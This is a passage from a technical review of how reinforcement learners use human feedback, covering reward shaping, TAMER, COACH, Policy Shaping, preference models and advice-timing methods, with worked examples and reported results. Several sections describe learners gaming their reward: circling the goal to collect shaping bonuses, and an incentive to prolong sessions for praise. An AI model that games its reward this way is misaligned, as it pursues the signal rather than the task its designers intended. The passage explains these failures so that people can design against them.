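The simplest method, which Sophie's program used, is to turn each button press into a number, add it to the task's own reward and let the learner maximize the total. It fails when the teacher's rewards give the learner a higher total for continuing to approach the goal than for reaching it.

Suppose reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1, and the teacher sends +1 for every step towards it and nothing for a step back. From two steps away, the learner can step forward, step back and repeat. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, repeating this loop forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. From one step away, finishing earns 2 in total (1 from the teacher and 1 from the task), while stepping back to repeat the loop is worth 0.9 × 5.3, or about 4.7. A learner with correct action values therefore never finishes unless the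 task reward exceeds about 3.7.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into such a loop in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designers had written that bonus themselves, and a person giving rewards by pressing a button has even less chance to check that the total reward doesn't favour a loop.

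### A bonus that cancels out

One repair is to charge the learner for moving away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so it is −2 two steps away, −1 one step away and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the last step earns 0 + 1 = 1. A step back from one step away earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. One lap of the loop now earns 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and endless laps earn 2 in total. Walking straight to the goal also earns 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. The bonuses no longer favour either choice, so the task reward, which the learner gets only by finishing, determines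 which is better.

On any path, each move adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next move subtracts it. If the goal has a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the learner did in between. Every action value in a state s therefore changes by the same amount, from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

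A good potential approximates the value of each state. In one test task that Klassen describes, a learner crosses a grid where each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of steps left, and the negative of that estimate serves as the potential.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its action values. Potential-based shaping therefore helps at the start of learning but, like the cliff walker's good starting values, does not prevent random moves.

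Advice such as "go left here" concerns an action, so a potential that depends only on the state cannot represent it. In the same year, Wiewiora and two colleagues extended the method to such advice by using a potential Φ(s,a) for each action in each state. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the learner's next action. This lowers each learned value by Φ(s,a). Because the reduction differs between actions, the learner has to add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses one.

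Suppose the designer gives left a potential of 1 and right a potential of 0 at a fork where the true values are 0.6 for left and 0.9 for right. The learner chooses the direction with the higher total of learned value and potential. At first, all learned values are 0, so the totals are 1 and 0, and the learner goes left as advised. With experience, the learned values approach −0.4 and 0.9, which brings the totals to 0.6 and 0.9. The learner then goes right, so the wrong advice has only delayed it.

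A designer can write such potentials in advance, but a live button press is not a difference between two potentials. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues pointed out in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that feedback that is infrequent or sometimes conflicts with the best policy violates the condition behind the guarantee. Other methods avoid the loop by giving the button press a different meaning.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's approval

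*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The learner does not use the task's reward. It builds a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts how much the teacher will approve of action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction.

The program trains the model by ordinary supervised learning. If the model predicts 0.2 for an action and the teacher sends +1, the error is 0.8, and the program raises the prediction by a fraction of that error. When the teacher sends nothing, the program doesn't change the model, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

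TAMER does not look ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that approval already reflects an action's consequences. In the loop example, the learner compares +1 for stepping forward with 0 for stepping back, so it always steps forward. It still would not learn which way to go from people who praised the virtual dog merely for being on the path.

Knox and Stone also found that their learners needed no random exploration. When the teacher disapproves of an action often enough, the learner predicts less approval for it than for another action and tries that one instead. This works only if the teacher knows which actions are good.

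In fast tasks, the teacher's button press arrives several actions late, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely each is to have caused the press. For a simulated car that acted about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone assumed that a reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

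Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks. In Tetris, nine people trained a learner by pressing one of two keys, and only their third attempt counted. By the third game, the learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone's reinforcement learner, which used SARSA, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best methods that search directly for a policy reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but they took thousands of games and learned nothing in the first few hundred. Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further.

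In the other task, Mountain Car, the car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to climb one of them. Over the first five attempts, learners trained by nineteen people did better on average than a SARSA learner that Knox and Stone had tuned for the first twenty attempts. After the first five, they did about equally well. The learners of the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than SARSA.

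TAMER thus learned fast and levelled off early, as one would expect of a learner that can only be as good as its teacher's judgment. Its early advantage is slightly smaller than it appears, because the teachers had practised on earlier learners whose games are not included in the results. Later work replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep network. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Deep TAMER (2018) allowed people to train learners on tasks with raw image input in short feedback sessions.

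### Eight ways to add the task's reward back

A task's reward is correct by definition but often sparse. A teacher's approval can supplement it because it is informative at every step, though it can be wrong. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine the two on Mountain Car. They tried each with two finished TAMER models, one from a typical teacher and one from the best of the nineteen. Each SARSA learner received a model and then trained on the task's reward of −1 per time step for 500 attempts.

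| | How the learner uses the predicted approval Ĥ | Total reward over 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds it to the task's reward, with a fading weight | Better than SARSA alone |
| 2 | Treats it as one more feature of the state and action | Worse than SARSA alone |
| 3 | Starts with action values that imitate it | Not consistently better than SARSA alone |
| 4 | Adds it to the action values permanently, for choosing and for learning | Better than SARSA alone |
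| 5 | Gains an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Better with the best teacher's model, much worse with the typical one |
| 6 | Adds it to the action values only when choosing, with a fading weight | Best of the eight |
| 7 | Lets TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| 8 | Uses it as a potential for each state | Little effect |

The two best methods change only which action the learner takes. The learner's stored values come only from the task's reward, so a flaw in the teacher's approval can waste time but cannot make a loop of actions look rewarding. In methods 1, 6 and 7, the teacher's influence shrinks by 2% after each attempt, to about 13% of its original strength after 100 attempts. Only methods 6 and 7 earned more total reward than the TAMER learner trained by the best teacher did on its own.

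Method 1, the simple addition from the start of this section, did well. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 at every time step, which penalizes delay, and the fading weight would eventually make any loop worthless. Whether simple addition is harmful therefore depends on the sizes of the rewards, which a designer can rarely check for a live teacher.

Method 8 comes closest to the shaping that guarantees an unchanged best policy, and it had the least influence of all the methods. It reduces the model to one number per state, the approval of the best action there, and so discards which action the teacher approved of. Knox and Stone conclude that people's feedback contains a lot of information about which action to take in a state and very little about which states are good to be in. They add that the teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which did not use information about states.

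The learner's starting values also mattered. SARSA alone did best when all values started at 0, which is higher than any real value in a task where every step gives a negative reward. An action's value then falls once the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to the others. With a teacher's model, this works against the advice, because the actions the teacher favours are the first to lose value. Almost all the combinations did better when the values started at about −120, roughly the total reward of a competent run.

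Several combinations ended at a level of performance that SARSA alone had not reached after 1,000 attempts, which is good evidence that the two signals complement each other in Mountain Car. It is less clear that method 6 would perform best on other tasks, since Knox and Stone tested only one task and reported each method with the best of four to six settings.

### COACH: approval relative to current behaviour

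TAMER treats approval as a fixed property of an action in a state. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues suggested that approval also depends on what the learner usually does. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as the action's advantage over the learner's current policy.

In an actor-critic learner, the critic's error δ already serves as an estimate of the advantage. COACH removes the critic and puts the teacher's feedback f in its place:

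change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that define the policy, and the gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to change them to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for common actions getting more chances to receive feedback.

Suppose a softmax learner takes either of two actions with probability 0.5, and the learning rate α is 0.5. Feedback of +1 for the first action raises its probability to about 0.62. When the probability is already 0.9, the same feedback raises it only to about 0.91. If a teacher praises both actions equally, the updates cancel out on average. A reward-maximizing learner would instead have an incentive to prolong the session to collect more praise.

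If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, this update follows the policy gradient, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that the learner converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But the teacher can't observe the policy directly and has to estimate it from the learner's actions. The dog experiment also only partly supported interpreting feedback as the advantage.

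COACH and TAMER respond differently to weak praise. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they first gave it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total, for staying still when it saw a ball. Then they trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove forward.

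TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so one small reward lowered its prediction. If it predicted 4 for staying and 3 for driving, for example, a reward of 1 could bring the prediction for staying below 3. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, so teachers can gradually give less praise, as people tend to do.

The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so COACH assigned feedback to what the robot did 0.2 seconds earlier. It also used eligibility traces to spread credit to older actions. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, the credit halved about every half second. For a special reward of +4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the teacher could approve of a whole sequence at once.

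With these tools, one of the researchers trained five behaviours in less than two minutes each. For one of them, the researcher taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the +4. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons, partly because it forgot those lessons. The comparison involved only one teacher, an expert who used the strategies that COACH was designed to support, so it is weak evidence of how the two would compare with ordinary users.

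### Policy Shaping: counting approvals

TAMER and COACH both use the size of the feedback. Griffith and colleagues keep only its sign. They treat each press as a label, "right" or "wrong", from a teacher who knows the best action but whose labels come out correct only with probability C. This number is the teacher's consistency. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is the best one is then

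C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before any feedback, the odds that an action is best are even. A "right" label is C/(1 − C) times as likely for a best action as for any other, so each "right" label multiplies the odds by that factor and each "wrong" label divides them by it. With C = 0.8, the factor is 4, so two more approvals than disapprovals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Only the difference, Δ, matters, so five approvals and three disapprovals give the same result as two approvals alone. With C = 0.55, a Δ of 2 gives a probability of only 0.60, and with C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

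This version allows several actions in a state to be best. Griffith and colleagues mostly assume that the teacher considers only one action best, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Each action then gets a weight of (C/(1 − C))^Δ, and the probability that it is best is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose Δ is 2 for left, 0 for forward and −1 for right, and C is 0.8. The weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, so the probability of being the best action is 0.93 for left, 0.06 for forward and 0.01 for right.

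The learner also has an opinion based on the task's reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The program draws random values from these ranges many times and counts how often each action comes out on top. This gives a second set of probabilities, and the learner combines the two by multiplying them:

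π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) × π_F(s,a)

Here π_R comes from the task's reward and π_F comes from the feedback. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the products to add up to 1.

At a fork with two actions, suppose the learner's experience gives left a 30% chance of being best and right 70%, while two approvals at C = 0.8 favour left by 16 to 1. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 0.3 × 16 to 0.7 × 1, so the learner goes left 87% of the time. If further experience raises its confidence in right to 99%, the ratio becomes 0.16 to 0.99, and it goes left only 14% of the time. The teacher's influence fades as the learner's own evidence grows, so no one has to decide how quickly to reduce it. The feedback also never enters the reward, so the learner cannot earn extra reward by walking in circles to collect approvals.

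Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of the video games Pac-Man (a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost) and Frogger (a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards). A program acted as the teacher. They compared their method with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the reward, and with action biasing and control sharing, which resemble Knox and Stone's best methods (6 and 7, respectively). The table shows the total reward over 300 games, compared with learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible.

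| | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate feedback | Frogger, moderate feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Policy Shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Perfect feedback means a correct label after every action. Moderate feedback means a label after half of the actions, with 80% of the labels correct. Policy Shaping came first in three of the four columns, and action biasing was better in the fourth.

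Reward loops appeared here too. In Frogger, any reward larger than 1 per label could send the reward-shaping learner into an endless loop when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. In Pac-Man, the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost chased it away.

In a larger Frogger game, with four cars and more than 33,000 states, the three competing methods did no better than a learner without a teacher. Their fading weights failed to help because the researchers had kept the settings from the smaller game. Policy Shaping still helped, since its only setting, C, describes the teacher and does not change with the size of the task.

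The tests favoured Policy Shaping in some ways. The program received the true value of C, while its competitors kept settings that the researchers had tuned for perfect feedback. Where several actions were equally good, Griffith and colleagues put a small penalty on all but one, so that the assumption of a single best action held. (A wrong estimate of C belongs with the effects of teachers' errors.)

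Like exact-match advice, counting labels separately for each state fails when states rarely repeat. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalizes from labelled states to similar ones. In simulation, their method did as well as or better than the methods they compared it with, on average over several settings.

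### What silence means

TAMER, COACH and Policy Shaping all ignore a teacher's silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested whether that wastes information. In the experiment, 26 volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They stayed silent after 30% of the actions. The learner received all the labels before it started, assumed that 70% were correct (C = 0.7), and combined them with Q-learning over 1,000 games.

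Each person first judged two videos without any instructions about silence, then judged mirror images of the same videos. Before the second round, half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. The table gives the average score over the 1,000 games on two game boards.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
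|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knows one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to be the best teacher, but people taught better. The program marked every departure from its own winning policy as wrong, even when the alternative would also have won, whereas people accepted several ways of winning. The result is encouraging for human teachers, but it mainly shows that the program's feedback was too strict.

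The researchers then reused the labels that people had given without special instructions and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Counting silence as "good" improved learning on both boards, and counting it as "bad" was worse. Even when people had been told that silence meant "could be better", the learner performed better if it treated silence as "good".

A further check weakens the evidence that people are silent when they are satisfied. The learner also did better when the researchers labelled every action in the videos "good" than when they labelled every action "bad". The recorded games were better than random play, so approving of anything in them was useful, whatever the teacher meant. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in other tasks.

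Silence can also mean different things from different teachers. Suppose one teacher praises 30% of good actions and scolds 90% of bad ones. That teacher is silent after 70% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, so silence favours the action being good by 7 to 1. If a teacher praises nearly every good action and rarely scolds, silence suggests the action was bad. SABL, which MacGlashan and colleagues describe, is related to Policy Shaping and estimates these habits for each teacher as it learns.

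### Live feedback and preference comparisons

When developers train a large language model on human judgments, they usually collect comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score R, so that the scores explain the choices. In the usual formula, answer A wins against answer B with probability

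1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

so a lead of 1 point means a win 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Robotics researchers use the same method with short recordings of behaviour instead of answers. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) contrasts it with TAMER, where the teacher gives numerical scores while the learner is acting. Both methods learn a model of what people like. But TAMER's model scores single actions, and the learner takes the highest-scoring one without looking ahead. A preference model scores a whole recording or answer, so the learner has to work out which of its many steps led to the score.

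Comparing whole recordings removes some of the problems of live feedback. The judge does not have to react within half a second, and there are no silences to interpret. A robot that walks back and forth in front of the goal would lose to one that reaches it, so the judge can penalize the loop without noticing that any single step is wrong. *CueLearner* notes that people also find it easier to compare two things than to score one. They can say how strongly they prefer one, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that such graded comparisons have worked better than a plain choice.

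The drawback is slower feedback. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers helped train a simulated robot to open a window by pressing an arrow key to choose between two animations shown side by side. The program asked for 20 comparisons after every 10,000 steps, 400 in all. Between these sessions, the robot practised with its current reward model, and nobody could object to what it was doing. This delay is acceptable in a simulator, or for a language model whose drafts only the judges read, but a real robot near a cliff could fall before anyone had a chance to disapprove.

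*Pref-GUIDE* combines the two kinds of feedback by collecting live scores and converting them into comparisons, but only between moments close together in time. Two scores from the same short period should rank the behaviour correctly even if the teacher's standards shift during training. The method then pools reward models from several people to reduce individual bias. The learner can keep training with the reward model after the teacher has left.

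## When should advice be given, and who should decide?

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher watched every step and could intervene at any of them. Few people can keep that up for long, and much of the advice has no effect because the learner was about to do the right thing anyway. There are three ways to time the help better: the learner can ask for it, the teacher can volunteer it, or a separate program can decide when it starts and stops.

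Letting the learner request advice makes sense because it may be able to identify gaps in its knowledge, but the teacher usually understands the task better, which is a reason to let the teacher decide when to offer advice. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021) lists the choice between these two approaches among the field's open problems.

### Asking when the actions look equally good

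Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, developed a method called Ask for Help. The learner requests an action from the teacher, carries it out and learns from the result as usual. García and Fernández describe two rules for when to ask. Under the uniform rule, the learner asks on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. Under the uncertainty rule, it asks when its highest and lowest action values are close:

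max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a) < threshold

With a threshold of 0.1, a learner that values left at 0.2 and right at 0.5 goes right without asking for advice. If it values left at 0.45 instead, it asks.

*Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Oliveira and Nunes, 2005) reviews Ask for Help and other early methods in which learning programs share information. It reports that the programs' average performance improved in all of these experiments.

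In a maze, the uncertainty rule can keep a learner asking for advice long after it has learned the route. Suppose the exit is ten steps away, reaching it earns 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A step in the right direction is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, one out and one back, so it is worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. These values are exact, yet they differ by less than 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.1 a fully trained learner would ask at every step. García and Fernández explain that the states of a maze are so well connected that the true values of the actions hardly differ.

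The opposite error is more dangerous. For example, the untrained cliff walker starts with all values at 0, gets a reward of −1 per step, has a learning rate α of 0.5, and asks for advice when the gap is below 0.6. On the first crossing, it asks on each edge square and the teacher says "forward". Moving forward lowers the value of that move to −0.5. On the second crossing, it asks again, and the value drops to −0.75. On the third crossing, the gap is too large for it to ask. The three moves it has never tried now have the highest values, and one of them goes over the edge.

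Lower starting values would avoid this. Like Knox and Stone, Torrey and Taylor found in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013) that learners benefit more from a teacher if their values start low, and used low starting values in all their experiments.

A learner that asks for advice whenever it is unsure also needs a rule for when to stop. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) shows that without one, a learner can take so much advice that it learns less well. Spreading the requests at random over training can reduce this problem, which is a point in favour of the simpler uniform rule. The paper also notes that a learner's uncertainty falls as it trains, whether or not the teacher contributes, so the learner can end up ignoring a teacher who could still help.

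Even a trained learner can be confident in the wrong place. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), agents trained on the video game CoinRun could ask a supervisor for help when conditions differed from those in training. Asking consistently improved their performance, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. (Some learners ask when a state is unlike any they have visited, which does not depend on their action values.)

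### Putting a price on the question

In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Vandenhof treats a request for help as an additional action that the learner can take in any state at a fixed cost. The learner must therefore weigh the answer's value against that cost.

Suppose asking costs 0.1. The learner is sure that right is worth 0.5, and it gives left a 20% chance of being worth 0.9 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. The answer would change its choice one time in five and gain it 0.4 each time, so asking is worth 0.08 and the learner should simply go right. If the chance were 50%, asking would be worth 0.2 and the learner should ask. In the maze, a wrong step costs less than 0.02, so at this price a single step is never worth a question. (These figures cover only the current visit. An answer that the learner remembers can also prevent later mistakes.)

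Vandenhof tested a deep Q-learning version of this idea in a maze and in the Atari game Freeway. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, and with the teacher's help it collected more total reward than standard reinforcement learning. The result depends on choosing a sensible penalty for each question, which is easy when the teacher is a program and harder when each question interrupts a person.

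### Volunteering on a budget

Torrey and Taylor put the limit on the teacher instead. A trained program watches another program learn the same task and may name the correct action only n times, its advice budget. It can't see the learner's values. To decide when to speak, it can use its own action values to measure how important a state is:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Suppose a trained teacher on the square at the cliff's edge values "forward" at −5, "back" and "inland" at −7, and "over" at −100. That square has an importance of 95. A square further inland, where the values run from −6 to −8, has an importance of only 2.

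Torrey and Taylor's four strategies would use a budget of 20 differently here. In *early advising*, the teacher gives advice in the first 20 states the learner visits. In *importance advising*, it gives advice only when I(s) reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 50, it would give advice only on the edge squares, and the budget would last for two crossings.

In *mistake correcting*, the learner announces each move in advance, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. If the learner mostly announces "forward", the same 20 pieces of advice could last for many crossings. The rule can still waste advice, however. If the walker announces "inland" on an edge square, the teacher uses a piece of advice to correct a mistake that would reduce the return by only 2, because a state's importance depends on its worst action, regardless of which action the learner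 announced.

In *predictive advising*, the teacher predicts the learner's moves instead of having the learner announce them. To do this, it trains a classifier after every game on the learner's latest moves. A wrong prediction can waste advice on a move the learner would have got right, or leave a mistake uncorrected.

Torrey and Taylor tested the strategies on Pac-Man with a budget of 1,000, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and on Mountain Car with a budget of 100. They described Pac-Man to the programs with either 16 simple features or 7 carefully designed ones. Trained programs averaged about 2,600 points with the 16 features and 3,800 with the 7, while random play earned 250. In Mountain Car, the programs divided the car's position and speed into either a coarse or a fine grid. The table compares how fast the learners improved, averaged over at least 30 runs.

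| Task | Teacher → learner | Correct predictions | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 16 → 16 features | 79% | All four; mistake correcting and predictive advising most |
| Pac-Man | 7 → 7 features | 86% | All but early advising; mistake correcting most |
| Pac-Man | 7 → 16 features | 61% | All four; predictive advising slightly less than importance advising |
| Pac-Man | 16 → 7 features | 86% | Only mistake correcting and predictive advising |
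| Mountain Car | Fine → fine grid | 45% | Mistake correcting and importance advising most; predictive no better than early advising |
| Mountain Car | Coarse → coarse grid | 52% | Only mistake correcting and importance advising |

A thousand well-timed pieces of advice is very little in Pac-Man, where an independent learner needs 400 to 800 games to learn. Using the advice to correct mistakes was the most reliable strategy, and using it when a mistake was predicted worked nearly as well if the predictions were good. The learners in the fourth row later outperformed their teachers because they had a better description of the game.

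The best pace for giving advice depended on the learner. Learners with 16 features did best when the teacher used most of its advice budget within ten games. When the teacher and learner both had 7 features, the best settings spread the budget over 20 games for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the strategies that use importance, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of programs and reported the best one, while early advising had no setting to tune. Importance advising with a threshold of 0 is the same as early advising, so with the best threshold it could hardly do worse. In Pac-Man, importance advising had a consistent but slight lead over early advising.

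A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014), tested a teacher that could give only 50 pieces of advice in a StarCraft duel. The learner controlled a soldier that had to shoot a stronger enemy from behind a barrier. With a good teacher, every strategy beat learning alone, and mistake correcting beat all the others. Importance advising was no better than early advising.

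Taylor and colleagues also tried measuring importance by the variance of the teacher's values or by their average distance from the mean. Neither measure made a significant difference in Pac-Man compared with the ordinary gap at a threshold of 100. The threshold seems to matter more than the formula, since at 250 the teacher gave advice so rarely that the learner did little better than it would have alone.

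All these strategies rely on the teacher's values, which describe what will happen if the teacher keeps playing. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) points out that these values are wrong for a learner that takes one piece of advice and then goes back to its own policy. For example, a trained teacher that never makes random moves may rate the path along a cliff as the best route, but a beginner that follows its advice onto the path and then explores may fall.

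A human teacher has no table of values to subtract, and García and Fernández note that human teachers step in whenever they feel they should, without any rule for the best time. To reduce the teacher's work, Walsh and colleagues (2011) had the teacher check only the total reward of each attempt and demonstrate the task when that reward was too low. The teacher doesn't have to follow every move, but help comes only after a poor attempt.

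### The same gap, read in opposite ways

Torrey and Taylor took their measure of importance, the gap between action values, from Clouse, but used it in the opposite way. In Clouse's Ask for Help, the learner requests advice when the gap between its own values is small, which suggests doubt. In importance advising, the teacher gives advice when its values are far apart, because the choice then matters. Both rules can pick the same state, since a beginner may see no difference between actions that an expert knows to be very different. At the edge of the cliff, for example, the untrained walker's gap is 0 and the teacher's is 95. But as the learner improves, its values approach the teacher's, and the two rules increasingly pick different states.

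*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared the rules in Pac-Man, using learners that had already played 100 games alone. Some learners asked when their own gap was below 30, which is Clouse's rule. Others asked when the gap was above 50, or when the state was unfamiliar. In the main teacher-led version, the teacher corrected mistakes wherever its own gap was above 200.

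After 200 games with the teacher, learners using the teacher-led version averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best method. Every method beat learning alone, but the differences among the methods other than the teacher-led one could be due to chance. Clouse's rule helped, but it had no clear advantage over correcting the learner's first mistakes until the advice budget ran out.

The teacher timed its advice better, but this took far more attention. It assessed 72,382 states on average before its budget ran out, compared with only 6,359 under the most demanding learner-led rule.

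Amir and colleagues then had the two programs decide together. The learner called the teacher when the learner's gap was large, and the teacher gave advice only if its own gap was also large and the announced move was wrong. After giving advice, the teacher kept watching until the learner no longer needed help. Scores were slightly higher than when the teacher decided alone, by 18.5 points on average, and the teacher assessed 64,711 states, about 11% fewer. But the teaching lasted 140 games instead of 90.

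Whether that is an improvement depends on the job. Someone sitting in a self-driving car would prefer fewer moments that need attention, even if they are spread over a longer period, while an expert training a robot in a laboratory would rather finish sooner. When the learners had first played 300 games alone, the joint method saved about 92,000 states of attention instead of 7,700, and lasted only 10 games longer than the teacher-led one.

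Combining Clouse's rule with the same teacher did worse than having the learner call the teacher at random half the time, and it needed more of the teacher's attention. The learner called the teacher in states where its values were close together, and the teacher usually found nothing important to correct there. The learner also passed through important states without calling.

Importance-based rules suit Pac-Man because one wrong move can end the game. Amir and colleagues expect them to work less well where the learner can easily reverse a mistake, and expect rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity to do better there. Mistakes are easy to reverse in a maze, but a small gap between values is a poor sign of uncertainty there, so the learner would need a different measure, such as the ranges of values in Griffith and colleagues' Bayesian Q-learning. With ranges around 0.914 and 0.895, the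 learner can tell which way to go if the ranges are narrow, but not if they are wide and overlap.

The teachers in all these tests were programs, which can assess a state instantly. A person asked to look at a game in progress first has to work out what is happening, so reducing the number of states by 11% may not reduce a person's effort by the same proportion.

### Leaving the timing to a separate program

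A third program can watch both the learner and the available help and learn from experience which should be in control. Lin, Deng and colleagues built such a program for robot arms in *UniIntervene++* (2026). They started from HIL-SERL, a system in which a human operator watches a robot learn and takes over to correct it, and they automated most of the operator's work.

At each decision point, the program chooses one of three controllers and lets it run for a number of steps:

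- the learner's current policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm back to a point on a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which uses the estimated positions of objects to put together a plan from ready-made movements, such as moving, gripping and holding

The program learns the value of each choice with a form of Q-learning. If a controller runs for k steps, the target for its value is the reward it collected, minus any penalties, plus γ^k times the value of the best controller available next. The program applies a penalty for each use of the two automatic helpers and another for time, so that it doesn't call for help needlessly.

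Suppose each controller would run for 10 steps, γ is 0.99, and calling a helper carries a penalty of 0.05. The helper would leave the robot in a state worth 0.8, and the learner would leave it in one worth 0.6. Ignoring the time penalty, the helper's value is 0.904 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.67 and the learner's is 0.904 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the program calls the helper. Once the learner can reach the state worth 0.8, its value rises to 0.72, above the helper's 0.67, and the program returns control to it. The program uses the same comparison to decide when to call for help, what kind of help to use and when to stop.

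A program that starts out with a reliable helper might never detect that the learner has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular stretches in which the learner must act without automatic help. The learner passes a stretch if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next stretch, while straying or a safety stop shortens it. All of the helpers' actions also go into the learner's training data, so it can learn from their corrections.

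They tested the system on one robot arm with five tasks: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They also ran HIL-SERL and two other automated systems from 2026. AutoSERL guides the robot using a single demonstration, and the original UniIntervene steps in when the expected reward keeps falling, using recovery behaviour it learned beforehand.

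| Averages over five tasks | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The difference in human control is very large. The difference in success is less certain, because UniIntervene++ was only 18 successes ahead of either of the two next best systems in 300 test attempts, and the original UniIntervene did better on the whiteboard task. The robot also received about as much help as before. Under UniIntervene++, a helper controlled 56% of the training steps, but that helper was almost always automatic.

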